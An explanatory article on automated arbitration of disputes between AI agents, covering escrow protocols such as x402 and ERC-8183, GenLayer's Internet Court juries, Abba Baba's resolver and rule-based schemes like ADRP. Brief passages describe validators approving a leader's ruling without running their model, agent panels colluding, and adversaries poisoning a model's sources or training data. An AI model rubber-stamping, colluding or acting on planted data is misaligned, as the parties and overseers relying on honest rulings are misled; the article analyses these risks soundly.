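# Automated arbitration of disputes between autonomous machines and software agents

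## How a dispute between software agents arises and reaches an arbiter

In automated arbitration, a computer program or an AI model decides a dispute instead of a person. Its proponents intend it for a new kind of commerce in which software buys and sells on somebody's behalf, often for sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Most of the systems are drafts, trials or recent launches, and they mainly handle disputes over digital work that one program orders from another.

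*AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, a Forbes Croatia article on one automated arbitration system, gives an example with most of the elements of such a dispute. The owner of a small online clothing shop uses software to handle much of its daily running. She asks it for a new logo, and it finds a designer who is also represented by software. The two programs agree on the design, price and delivery date, and the shop's program deposits the payment where neither side can access it. The logo that arrives looks very good, but a reverse image search suggests that it was taken from someone else's portfolio.

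Both programs are agents, which are pieces of software, usually built on a language model, that act and transact for a person or firm. The shop owner and the designer are their principals, the people they act for and whose money is at stake. The deposit is in escrow, which means it stays locked until a stated condition releases it to the seller or returns it to the buyer. In many systems built for agents, the escrow is held by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules, regardless of what either party argues. Once the other portfolio has come to light, an arbiter still has to decide whether the condition holds. The arbiter may be a person, an AI model, a group of models or a program.

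An arbiter over an escrow can only send the money to one party or the other. The artist whose work the logo resembles is not a party to the contract, and refunding the shop does not settle a copyright claim if the logo is already on the website. Other questions lie outside the escrow too. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an April 2026 article from the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR), lists several: what an agent agreed to, on whose authority, under what terms and in which jurisdiction. If the shop owner never allowed her agent to spend that much, for example, the quality of the logo is irrelevant.

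### What goes wrong, and what evidence it leaves

Non-delivery is the simplest complaint. If the designer's agent never sends anything, the escrow contract holds a payment but no record of a submission, and a program can check this. Without an escrow, the evidence is weaker. The blockchain records the payment, but only the two sides' own logs record whether the seller's server returned a file, and those logs may conflict.

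Proving that a delivery was late requires a deadline and a timestamp. A blockchain provides the timestamp without extra effort, but it records when the seller posted a reference to the work, and the file itself may not have become readable until a day later.

Wrong delivery means that the seller delivered something other than what the agents agreed on, such as a photograph of a logo instead of an editable file, or last year's dataset instead of this year's. The evidence comes from comparing the delivered item with the agreement, so it is weak if the agreement is vague. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. It can therefore prove which file the seller submitted, but not that the file is a logo.

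Some disputes are about work that arrives on time and in the right format but is poorly done. The evidence is then the brief, the work, perhaps the messages the agents exchanged, and somebody's opinion of the quality.

The copied logo counts as wrong delivery if the agents wrote "original work" into their terms. Otherwise, the shop has to argue that the logo is of poor quality because it resembles someone else's. Either way, most of the evidence is outside the transaction, in the other portfolio, the date of the picture in it and the designer's working files. The arbiter also has to decide how much likeness is too much.

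### Objective and subjective disputes

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of the infrastructure for agent commerce, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide tasks by whether they have a checkable acceptance condition. Their reference case is a sorting job. The buyer commits to a list, and the seller is paid if the output contains exactly the elements of that list in sorted order. Anybody can rerun this check and should get the same answer. A dispute is objective if a program can settle it by checking a defined condition, and subjective if the task calls for judgement, as with research, design or most writing.

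Which kind of dispute arises depends largely on the acceptance criteria, the conditions that the parties agree on before the work and that a delivery must meet. A single job often has both objective and subjective criteria. A brief for a logo may well ask for "an SVG file, under 200 kilobytes, by Friday at five", which is objective, and for a design that "suits a young clothing brand", which is not. Agents can make a dispute more objective by writing criteria that a program can check, but such criteria usually only approximate what the buyer wants. If the shop's agent had required that a named image search return no match above some similarity score, the arbiter would only have to check the score, but a dishonest designer would know exactly how far to alter a stolen logo.

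Sun and colleagues point out that a cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly shows that the work meets the agreed acceptance condition only if the statement being proved includes that condition. Otherwise, a seller could run a different program from the one the buyer ordered and still produce a valid proof.

### Physical goods and machines

In the Forbes Croatia article, the dispute over the couch is harder to settle than the one over the logo, because a smart contract cannot inspect a couch. The couch may arrive in the wrong colour, two weeks late, or damaged, with the seller maintaining that the damage happened after delivery. Someone must first record what happened, using a photograph, a courier's scan or a sensor log, and the record often comes from a device that one of the parties controls.

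Even disputes that look objective can be hard to settle when the records are unreliable or incomplete. A program can instantly check the condition "the container never rose above eight degrees" against a temperature log, but if the logger sat next to the cooling vent, the result will be about the wrong part of the container. Accurate records can also fail to settle a dispute. A photograph of a torn couch doesn't show when the tear happened. A charging station and a delivery robot may each keep an accurate log of their own meter and still differ on how much electricity passed between them.

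There seems to be no published case of two physical machines taking a dispute of this sort to an automated arbiter. The closest example in use is Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for real-time pictures, videos and reports. It sends contested images to Internet Court, a system of AI juries that The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) dates to 10 July 2026. Forbes Croatia mentions a video of a bombed school in Gaza and footage from the streets of Tehran. The jury considers when and where the user made the recording, related posts and the user's earlier activity, then rules on whether the material is authentic. Much of that ruling rests on information other than the picture itself. A buyer's photograph of a damaged couch would come with far less of this information, since few people will have posted about the same couch.

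### What a payment proves

The most widely used payment protocol for agents, x402, has no escrow in its basic form. It is named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. An agent asks a server for a paid resource, and the server replies with code 402 and its terms. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer the sum, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. A relay service called a facilitator then posts the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

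The payment leaves good evidence that the holder of a certain key agreed to pay a certain amount to a certain address. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised the agent's purchase, according to Hodge (2026) in *Who's Actually Paying?*. With both protocols in place, the shop owner could show that she allowed the purchase and that her agent made the payment, but she could not show anything about the logo. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that both protocols authorise payment without establishing that the work conforms.

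They also ran the x402 reference software on a local blockchain and provoked failures in it. Under the default settings, the server did the work before the payment was final, and in both cases built to break this order, the seller finished the work but was not paid. When the researchers made payment come first, the buyer paid and received no service in both corresponding cases. In another test, an authorisation for one resource also worked for a different resource at the same price, until the researchers added a signed commitment to the particular request. These few constructed cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

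The buyer is in a poor position after such a failure. Ling and colleagues note that the facilitator only relays money to the seller and never returns it, and Hodge points out that no human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. In the Ethereum developers' forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a developer of evaluation software wrote that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work". The developer has a commercial interest in this claim, but Sun and colleagues' tests of x402 support it. So does their assessment of AP2, though they based it on documentation and did not run the protocol.

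Less money is exposed to such disputes than the headlines suggest. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of about 138.5 million transactions by the end of September 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries much of the traffic. Ling and colleagues had already examined 136.7 million settlements there, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June. They found that 85% of these settlements were wallets paying themselves or payments inside clusters of linked wallets. The value of independent trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and they do not think that blockchain data can narrow this range. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the volume since May 2025 at roughly $15.0 million after its own adjustments.

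Hodge, who writes for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, tries to separate agents from ordinary scripts, and his September 2026 estimate is probably the most useful one available. He starts with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, or about 26 cents each. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, appears to come from agents. Hodge concedes that this may be too low, because his tests use varied prices as a sign of an agent, so an agent that repeatedly buys the same thing is counted as a script. But the estimate covers anything an agent pays for, including plain data services, so the amount that agents pay each other is presumably smaller.

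Nobody appears to have published a count of disputes between agents. x402 disputes can't be counted from the blockchain, because a purchase leaves the same record whether the buyer receives something good or something worthless.

### A job under ERC-8183

Escrow closes part of this gap by holding the money until someone has looked at the work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a registry for AI agents, describes x402 payments that go into a shared escrow contract. The contract pays the seller later, and an evaluator may check the delivery first. The evaluator is the arbiter that an escrow contract names to accept or reject the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for such contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. It was first filed on 25 February 2026 and is still a draft.

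The draft has three roles. The client pays, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides. A job is always in one of six states: Open, Funded, Submitted, Completed, Rejected or Expired. The logo job, priced at 100 tokens, would go through these states as follows.

The shop's agent, as the client, creates the job with a description, an expiry time and the evaluator's address, which puts the job in the Open state. The two agents then agree on the price. The client can still cancel while the job is Open. When the client pays the 100 tokens into the contract, the job becomes Funded. After that, the client cannot withdraw the money at will, which protects a provider that has begun work.

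When the logo is ready, the designer's agent submits a reference to it, a string of 32 bytes that will typically be a hash of the file. The file itself travels by some other route. The job is now Submitted, and only the evaluator may complete or reject it. (The evaluator can also reject a funded job before anything has come in.)

Who receives the 100 tokens depends on who acts next. The sums below assume a 2% platform fee and a 1% evaluator's fee. Both rates are invented for the example, but the draft's reference code allows for both fees.

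| How the job ends | Who ends it | Provider gets | Client gets back | Platform gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | The evaluator | 97 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected | The evaluator | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Expired | Anyone, after the deadline | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the reference code, the evaluator earns its fee only by approving the work. An evaluator that spends an hour tracing the logo to another portfolio and then rejects it is paid nothing. Crapis and colleagues leave fees optional, so a platform could also pay for rejections, but it would have to arrange that itself.

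The table simplifies what happens at expiry. Once the deadline passes, a refund can be claimed, but the job stays open until someone sends the claim or the provider is paid. In the reference code, the functions for submitting and completing work do not check the clock, so an approval that arrives after the deadline still pays the provider if it arrives before the refund claim. Sun and colleagues ran the escrow locally and found that it does make these late payments while the funds remain.

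Suppose the designer did honest work and submitted it on Tuesday, the deadline is Friday, and the evaluator's server is down all week. On Friday the client can take back all 100 tokens, just as if the evaluator had rejected the work. The designer gets nothing and cannot force a decision, while the client may well have the file already. Crapis and colleagues explain the rule as a way for clients to recover their money without an explicit rejection. This is reasonable when the provider has stopped responding, but the contract applies the same rule when the evaluator has.

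The evaluator may also be the client. The draft explicitly allows this for jobs with no third party to judge them, and in the forum thread on *ERC-8183* this was the reply to a participant who wanted clients to be able to release payment themselves. It is quick and cheap for a routine purchase with no disagreement. In a dispute, however, the shop would judge its own complaint. It could reject the logo or simply wait until Friday, so the provider would lose the protection it gained when the client funded the job. A provider can read the evaluator's address before starting and refuse the job, but the address does not reveal its owner, and the client could name a second wallet of its own. *SoK* (2026), an earlier survey of security in agent commerce that shares its short title with the review by Sun and colleagues, also warns of the opposite arrangement, in which the provider bribes the evaluator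 or secretly runs it. With an evaluator, the two agents need to trust each other less, but both must trust the evaluator.

The core standard allows no appeal. Crapis and colleagues write that it has "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final", and completion is final too. One forum participant asked for a path from Rejected back to Funded, so that a provider whose work narrowly fell short could revise it, but the draft has none. Optional add-on contracts, which the client chooses when creating the job, can block a completion or a rejection, but they cannot reopen a finished job or block a refund after expiry.

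So any second opinion has to come before the evaluator sends its one decision. The draft allows this because the evaluator's address may belong to a smart contract, which can run checks chosen by its makers or gather signed opinions from outside before it completes or rejects the job. The address could also belong to an AI model's operator or a human arbitrator. The choice may not matter much for objective work. A forum participant who had run a similar system since December 2025, with an AI coordinator as evaluator, wrote that the choice for subjective work is "where the real complexity lives". Whoever holds the address has limited time, because the client's refund gets closer while a careful review or an appeal is under way.

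## The case for letting AI models decide

The first argument for AI arbiters is that they cost less than the alternatives. Albert Castellana runs GenLayer Labs, the company that built the blockchain behind Internet Court, and he told Forbes Croatia that he is not trying to compete with the courts. His example is a dispute over $10,000, where a lawyer would cost too much and his system might produce a ruling for a few cents. David Riudor, who heads the GenLayer Foundation, which helps govern the network, thinks the system is most useful for smaller transactions, where hiring a lawyer makes no sense but doing nothing is still expensive.

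Without an AI ruling, many such disputes would realistically get no ruling. The shop owner with the copied logo would probably write off her money. An arbiter worse than a good judge could still be worth having, as long as honest buyers and sellers do better with it than without it.

GenLayer's own comparison, with full court proceedings, is less convincing. The Sociable gives an average of 344 days for a civil dispute in the United States, and Riudor gave DL News figures of 430 days and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. But a person with a small claim, such as one over a logo, is more likely to go to a small-claims court, ask the card company for a refund or complain to the platform. The argument is therefore strongest where none of these is available, as with x402 payments.

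Proponents also point out that agents trade at all hours. Abba Baba (2026), a network on which agents hire one another, says a human review takes 48 to 72 hours, while agents make decisions within seconds. An agent that has handed out ten jobs in parallel may be unable to plan its next step while the money for one of them is frozen. Abba Baba also expects the queue for human reviewers to limit the whole network as transactions increase.

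Castellana and the crypto investor Arthur Hayes raise the problem of enforcement in an episode of the podcast Unchained, *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*. Nobody can jail an agent, so the money in escrow may be the only leverage one side has over the other. The other side can sue an agent's principal, but only if it can find out who that is. Castellana distrusts ordinary courts because of a much larger case, in which a company he used to run lost $150 million when a custodian misplaced two cryptographic keys.

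The sums involved so far only partly support the cost argument. Hodge's average x402 payment was about 26 cents, so a ruling that costs a few cents would use up a tenth or more of the amount in dispute. Even an AI jury is therefore expensive for the smallest purchases, and is probably best suited to jobs worth between a few dollars and a few thousand. A large volume of disputes is also still only a forecast. Forbes Croatia cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer trade by 2030, but the agent payments Hodge could identify so far are a tiny fraction of that.

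### Words that a program cannot apply

People put words such as "reasonable", "original" or "of professional quality" into contracts because they cannot foresee every case. A language model can at least read such words and compare them with the facts.

ENTER.CO's *Crean la "Internet Court" para resolver disputas entre agentes de IA* describes an example from the launch of Internet Court. An agent buys access to an AI model, the activity log shows that the service went down, and the buyer receives compensation under the agreed terms. If the terms promise 99.5% availability, a program can read the log and settle the matter without a jury. But if the terms excuse interruptions for "reasonable maintenance" and the service was down for six hours on a Monday morning, somebody has to decide whether the interruption was reasonable, even though the log is accurate and both sides accept it.

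GenLayer presents its network as the missing part of agent commerce because neither x402 nor A2A, a protocol agents use to find each other and exchange tasks, specifies how to resolve disputes. GenLayer's contracts can fetch web pages and pass text and images to a language model during a case. In the logo dispute, a model could therefore compare the two pictures and read the date on the other portfolio.

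GenLayer's *FAQ* describes the network as a first instance that complements existing legal systems. This claim is more modest than Riudor's phrase "court of the internet" and easier to defend. Some mistakes are acceptable in a first instance if the losing party can take the dispute elsewhere, but in a dispute over a $50 logo they usually can't.

### Hall's argument from prediction markets

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a model can also be fairer than human arbiters who have money at stake. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the article. Hall is a research adviser there and also advises start-ups and blockchain protocols.

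On a prediction market, people bet on future events, and somebody must later decide what happened. Hall describes a market of more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so the result depended on whether the market should follow official information or credible reporting. In another market, traders bet on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the rules relied on a federal website that nobody updated until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

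Hall proposes that whoever opens a market should name the exact version of a model, the exact prompt and the sources it may consult, and record all this on a blockchain before anyone bets. After the event, that model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid. The model has no stake in the result and nobody can bribe it, whereas the token holders who vote on disputed outcomes on UMA may have bet on them. Hall adds that models are improving rapidly and should be able to settle many markets accurately, though he says experiments on their accuracy are still under way.

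Hall acknowledges that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. An adversary could plant a story in a source that the model consults or, with much more effort and less certainty, tamper with its training data. Hall therefore wants platforms to start with low-stakes markets. He also wants people to keep deciding which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. Ordinary errors worry him less as long as the model is predictable, because traders know in advance which model will judge and can allow for its habits.

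This reply works better for a betting market than for a botched delivery. A designer's agent that sells thousands of logos could raise its prices a little to cover occasional bad rulings, but a shop that buys one logo cannot spread the risk. The evidence about a logo also comes largely from the two parties, who can easily shape it, while the facts of an election appear in many newspapers that no trader controls.

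Although a model cannot take a bribe, the person who runs it can, and might then change the prompt, withhold a file or misreport its answer. Recording the model and prompt in advance helps only if others can check that they produced the ruling. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall's proposal, argues that AI judges can fix these markets only if their decisions are reproducible.

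A company called Gensyn has built something close to this in Delphi, a prediction market where the person who opens a market names the judging model beforehand. According to the company's statements in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, its software produces identical results on any supported hardware, so anyone can rerun a decision and compare. Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 ‘델파이’ 운영 개시* lists a16z crypto, which published Hall's argument, among Gensyn's investors, so the firm has a financial interest in the kind of market he recommends. His argument may still be right, but accuracy measurements from someone without such an interest would be more convincing.

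### A case before Internet Court

Internet Court has several models vote instead of relying on one model fixed in advance, and it allows appeals. The AI juries run on GenLayer. The name also refers to a broader open standard. According to ENTER.CO, this standard extends from how agents find each other to how disputes are settled, and it also accepts UMA and another arbitration service, Kleros, as adjudicators.

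Under the instructions that Internet Court (2026) published for agents in March, the two agents record a statement that will later prove true or false, guidelines for judging it, and definitions of the evidence that counts, all before any work starts. For the logo, the statement might be "The delivered logo is the designer's original work". The guidelines could allow standard fonts but rule out a recognisable copy, and the evidence could include the file, dated pages from other portfolios and the designer's sketches. If both agents later agree on the outcome, the case ends immediately. Otherwise they submit their evidence, and the jury finds for one party or returns "undetermined".

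The network picks five validators at random. A validator is a participant who runs a computer on the network and has deposited tokens as security. Each validator uses a language model, and according to Forbes Croatia, each of the five uses a different one, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. One validator becomes the leader, runs the case through its model and proposes a ruling, such as a refund for the shop.

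The other four validators put the same case to their own models and compare the answers with the leader's proposal. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, so none can wait to see which side is winning and join it. However, they can see the leader's proposal from the start, so a validator could save the cost of running a model by simply approving it. If the proposal was sound, that vote would look the same as an honest one. GenLayer's *FAQ* says dishonest validators can lose part of their deposit, but on a subjective question it is hard to tell dishonesty from an unusual opinion.

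If a majority agrees with the leader, the ruling stands provisionally. GenLayer's *Optimistic Execution Agreeing on the Unagreeable* says that an odd number of validators guarantees agreement, but concedes a few paragraphs later that some transactions remain undetermined. An odd number guarantees a majority for or against the proposal, but if three of the five validators reject a refund, they may not agree on what should happen instead.

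An agent or a person then has 30 minutes to challenge the ruling. The challenger must deposit a sum of money, called a bond, and loses it if the challenge fails. GenLayer also describes the payment as covering the cost of the new round, which is considerable because many more models have to run. The network chooses a new leader and roughly doubles the panel, from five validators to 11. Each new appeal opens another window for challenges, and appeals can continue until nobody objects or every validator on the network has taken part.

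If the panel kept growing by the same rule, it would go from 11 to 23, 47 and 95, and would pass 1,500 on the eighth appeal. Unchained gives 1,500 as the maximum and describes a verdict "in minutes", but a case that went through every appeal could take several hours, because each ruling opens a new 30-minute window. Users can avoid the series of appeals by paying in advance for all the validators to take part, and a contract's developer can set a starting number higher than five.

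Most of the network does nothing unless somebody objects, so the sequence keeps ordinary cases cheap. Castellana justifies the larger panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. Lindsay Lin, chief operating officer of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, doubts that language models are independent enough, since many share training data and patterns of error. She still expects people to use AI for low-value disputes because it is cheaper and faster than human jurors.

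### When two different answers count as the same

Ordinary blockchains work because every computer that repeats a calculation gets exactly the same result. But five language models may all favour a refund and each explain it differently, and even the same model may word its answer differently the next time. GenLayer therefore needs a rule for deciding when two outputs agree. It calls this rule the equivalence principle, and the developer of each contract sets it.

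GenLayer uses storm insurance as an example. One validator searches the news and reports a hurricane, while another reports a hurricane making landfall. If the policy covers any hurricane, the developer can treat the two answers as equivalent. If it pays only when the storm reaches land, the rule must treat them as different, because only the second answer supports a payout.

The contract can compare validators' outputs in three ways. It can require them to be identical, which suits plain facts and calculations. It can use a language model to judge whether two outputs match according to stated criteria, though this adds another judgement that may be wrong. Or it can apply a custom test written by the developer. In GenLayer's sample program, a model plays a wizard who guards a gold coin, and an adventurer asks for it. Each validator runs the same prompt, and the program compares only the true-or-false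 field that records whether the wizard gives up the coin, not the models' reasons.

In the logo example, such a test would count two validators as agreeing if one ordered a refund because the logo was copied and the other because the file was in the wrong format. This is tolerable for an escrow, since the money goes to the same place either way. But validators may vote unanimously while disagreeing completely about the facts, and their rate of agreement depends partly on how coarse a comparison the developer chose. A high rate would therefore be weak evidence that the rulings are correct.

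### Abba Baba's single resolver

Abba Baba replaced its voting panels of agents with fixed checks and a single AI model. Its first version sent some disputes to five randomly chosen agents from the network, who had 48 hours to vote. The company dropped the panels in its second version because they took too long, groups of agents could collude on each other's cases, and agents had to stake their own reputation scores to take part. It now advertises a ruling in 30 seconds with no filing fee and no human arbitrator. The company says the panels produced no better outcomes than a single AI verdict, but it gives no figures.

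When a buyer opens a dispute, the contract freezes the money in escrow. Both sides then have five seconds to submit evidence. After that, a program looks for clear cases. If the seller delivered nothing, the buyer gets a refund. If the delivery arrived on time and the seller's "proof hash" matches the "criteria hash" the parties recorded at the outset, the seller wins.

It is unclear what this match proves. A hash of a finished logo cannot equal a hash of its brief, because they are different files. The check would make sense if the buyer already knew the exact output, but few buyers would pay for a file they could already identify by its hash. If the program only compares the two strings, a seller could copy the criteria hash into the proof field and win without delivering anything useful. Abba Baba may have a safeguard against this, but its description of the process does not mention one.

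If the quality is in dispute or the evidence conflicts, Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model from the AI company Anthropic, receives the case and recommends an outcome with reasons. It can award the money to the buyer or the seller or divide it between them. If one side gets all the money, its reputation score rises by one point and the other side's falls by three, while a split changes neither score. The scores limit the size of future jobs. An agent with fewer than 10 points can trade up to $10 at a time, and one with 10 to 19 points up to $25.

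If the model is unavailable or not confident enough, the case waits for a human administrator at Abba Baba to decide it. The 30 seconds therefore apply only to cases that the program or the model can handle.

### Speed, cost, evidence and recourse

| | Internet Court on GenLayer | Abba Baba |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five validators with different models, more on appeal | Fixed checks, then one model |
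| Claimed speed | About 100 seconds, final after 30 minutes without an appeal | About 30 seconds |
| Claimed cost | A few cents; the challenger pays for an appeal | No filing fee |
| Evidence | Material that fits the agreed definitions; the contract can also fetch web pages and images | Hashes, delivery time and whatever the parties submit within five seconds |
| Recourse | Larger panels | No appeal described |

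The speeds for GenLayer come from Castellana, as reported in CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* (2025). The difference between 30 seconds and 30 minutes hardly matters to a person who has ordered a logo, but it may matter to an agent that needs the frozen money for its next job. Most of the extra time is there to allow for an appeal.

The time allowed for noticing a problem matters more than the time allowed for ruling on it. Abba Baba gives buyers five minutes to raise a dispute unless the parties agree on a longer period, such as 72 hours for work that a person will review. The shop's agent would have to run its image search within those five minutes. It would also need its evidence ready before it complained, because five seconds is not enough time to find the other portfolio, let alone for the designer to look for old sketches. GenLayer's half hour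 is longer, but a principal who is asleep when the ruling arrives still depends on her agent to challenge it.

Privacy can keep the arbiter from seeing the best evidence. Abba Baba lets agents encrypt a delivery so that only the buyer and seller can read it, and has them submit descriptions and hashes to the platform instead. The model may then have to judge the quality of a report without seeing it, based on the two opposing agents' claims.

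The two systems also distribute power differently. Abba Baba's smart contract, which the company emphasizes, applies whatever ruling the holder of the resolver role sends it, and on the test network that holder is Abba Baba. The company concedes that it must still decide who should have this authority before it handles real money. On GenLayer, a dishonest operator would have to win over other validators, and a loser who suspected foul play could pay for a larger panel, though that panel might not reach a better answer.

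### What is in use

VentureBeat's *GenLayer launches a new method to incentivize people to market your brand* reported on Asimov, GenLayer's first test network to reward its participants. The company announced another test network, Bradbury, in January 2026. In mid-2026, Castellana told Forbes Croatia that the beta version handled about 350,000 transactions a day, including 20,000 to 25,000 decisions. A public version, with a token to attract more validators, was to follow later in the year, but there is no sign that it has launched. Castellana said that some of the largest prediction markets were assessing the system but waiting for the full release.

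The 20,000 to 25,000 decisions cannot all be disputes between agents. A decision on GenLayer is any question that a contract submits to the validators, and the one named customer, Collective Memory, asks whether pictures are authentic. Hodge's highest estimate of agents' spending, $1.9 million since May 2025, would also come to only about 15,000 x402 payments a day if the payments were of average size, which is fewer than the number of decisions. Castellana's count comes from the company itself, and nobody outside it appears to have checked it.

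GenLayer does not appear to have published accuracy figures for Internet Court or a collection of rulings with the evidence behind them. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the juries decide well, how often losers appeal or how often a larger panel reverses a smaller one. The price of a few cents is also untested, because it will depend on what validators charge once they work for real money.

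Abba Baba's resolver was available in February 2026 on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no monetary value. Its rulings and score changes are visible on the blockchain, but they don't show whether the right side won. Delphi is further along. Gensyn opened its main network on 22 April 2026 and pays people who open markets a share of the trading volume in stablecoins (tokens like USDC). However, Delphi settles bets rather than disputes between buyers and sellers over a piece of work.

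## The case for deciding by rules fixed in advance

Internet Court asks agents to agree on guidelines before the work starts, but AI models still have to interpret them. Other designers want to leave almost nothing to interpret. They think the buyer and seller should agree on acceptance criteria that a program can check, and the program should then release or refund the money, so that neither side would have to trust an arbiter's judgement.

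*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives examples of rules narrow enough for a program to check. One requires every payment to go to an approved merchant and stay under a cap, so the program needs only the merchant's name and the amount. Another requires a matching permission on record before an agent uses any tool listed as destructive, but it doesn't cover dangerous tools that nobody thought to list. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) extends the approach to whole jobs. The buyer locks the fee together with a hash of a structured agreement, and an evaluator later compares the outcome with the criteria in that agreement.

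A condition can also look checkable when it isn't. Version 0.1 of Google's AP2 allowed an escrow to pay out on "delivery-confirmation". Stone (2026) pointed out on a web standards mailing list that this version did not specify what triggers the payment, what form the confirmation takes or what happens if none arrives. Two agents could therefore agree to such a term without giving a program anything to check.

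### Letting code set the price

Code can prevent some disputes by fixing a term of the deal before anyone can disagree about it. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a program, rather than the agents' language models, sets the price. The buyer's side records a private maximum, and the seller's software submits a private minimum as a sealed bid. The program sets the price halfway between the seller's minimum and either the buyer's maximum or the catalogue price, whichever is lower.

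In Cognizant's example, a holiday package has a catalogue price of $1,050. The buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept as little as $910, so the price is the midpoint, $955. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no deal. Neither agent can later claim to have agreed on a different price, because neither chose the $955.

Buyers and sellers can still lie about their limits. A seller who claimed a minimum of $970 would get $985, which is $30 more for the same package. Cognizant concedes that the method does not guarantee honest bids and that it ignores quality, timing and cancellation terms. A buyer who paid $955 could therefore still have good reason to complain about the room.

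### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

A log of what an agent did can be complete and accurate even when the buyer got the wrong thing. Stone (2026) bases the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol on this distinction in *ADRP*. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would publish the list of approved arbitrators.

ADRP treats a dispute as cryptographic if it concerns the records themselves, such as whether someone altered the log, whether the agent's authorisation had expired, or whether the agent went beyond the purchase it was allowed to make. Code settles these disputes, and the protocol forbids sending them to arbitrators. A dispute is semantic if it concerns what the buyer received, for instance because the work is poor or the terms were ambiguous. The parties are supposed to resolve it using the acceptance criteria they attached to the purchase, with arbitration if those criteria are missing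 or not detailed enough.

The criteria can contain four types of check. For the logo, a pattern check could test whether the file name ends in ".svg". A schema check, which compares structured data with a template, could test whether the delivery includes a file, a licence and a list of fonts. A small program, identified by its hash so that nobody can swap it, could measure the file size. The fourth type marks a criterion for human review, and the shop would need it for "suits a young clothing brand". A recording tool runs the checks on delivery. Under the default settings, the seller gets paid if the buyer does not object within 72 hours.

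An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. For purchases up to $1,000, the shop owner would have 72 hours to confirm her agent's flag, compared with Abba Baba's five minutes and GenLayer's 30 minutes. Filing costs 10% of the purchase price, with a minimum of $1. She would pay $5 to dispute a $50 logo, but disputing an average x402 payment of 26 cents wouldn't make sense because the fee would exceed the payment.

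The rules are not fully consistent. Stone lists late delivery among the semantic disputes, although a clock is enough to settle it. A more serious conflict concerns work that meets the formal terms but is unfit for the buyer's purpose, such as an ugly logo that passes every check. One rule sends every such complaint to arbitrators, while another closes the dispute automatically when all the checks pass.

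Stone's worked example shows what happens when an order lists no checks. A small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel stay in Portland, Oregon, but the order does not name the state, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine. A panel decides that the choice was reasonable but not what the business wanted, so it returns $175 to the business and leaves $75 with the hotel's side. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee.

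The business left out the state because it did not notice the ambiguity, so it probably wouldn't have written a check on the state either, even though that check would have caught the mistake. Acceptance criteria work best against problems that somebody has foreseen.

### Who writes the checks

Few shop owners buying a logo will write pattern checks themselves, so ADRP requires a helper that turns plain English into checks. Stone expects the system to become uneconomic for purchases under $10 without one, but he leaves its design open. If the helper is a language model, its judgement will still shape the outcome, but before the work starts, when both sides can read the checks and refuse them. That seems a real advantage over a ruling made after the money is locked.

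It is unclear how many disputes such checks would settle. Stone declines to promise more than 90%. He writes that about 40% of cases at the arbitration service Kleros depend on unclear terms, and that automatic resolution at companies such as eBay and Upwork peaks at between 60% and 95%. He cites no study for either claim.

The draft also contains two estimates of the chance that a typical purchase would come with adequate criteria, 25% and 35% to 45%. Both come from members of a nine-agent brainstorming panel with names like "Archaeologist" and "EpistemicAuditor", so they are probably language model output. Stone calls for a 90-day trial before launch and would reconsider the design if checks settled fewer than 60% of disputes by day 60. No results from such a trial appear to be public.

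### The earlier protocol, and the status of both

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), an older proposal with a similar name, standardises how agents file a claim, submit evidence and receive an award, but lets the parties choose how the case is decided. In one sample filing, a seller's agent claims $5,000 because a response time exceeded 200 milliseconds, and asks for expert determination, in which an expert establishes the facts and applies a formula agreed in advance. This comes close to Stone's approach, but the agents could use the same messages to take the claim to mediation or arbitration, and the sample award comes from a panel of two AI models and a human.

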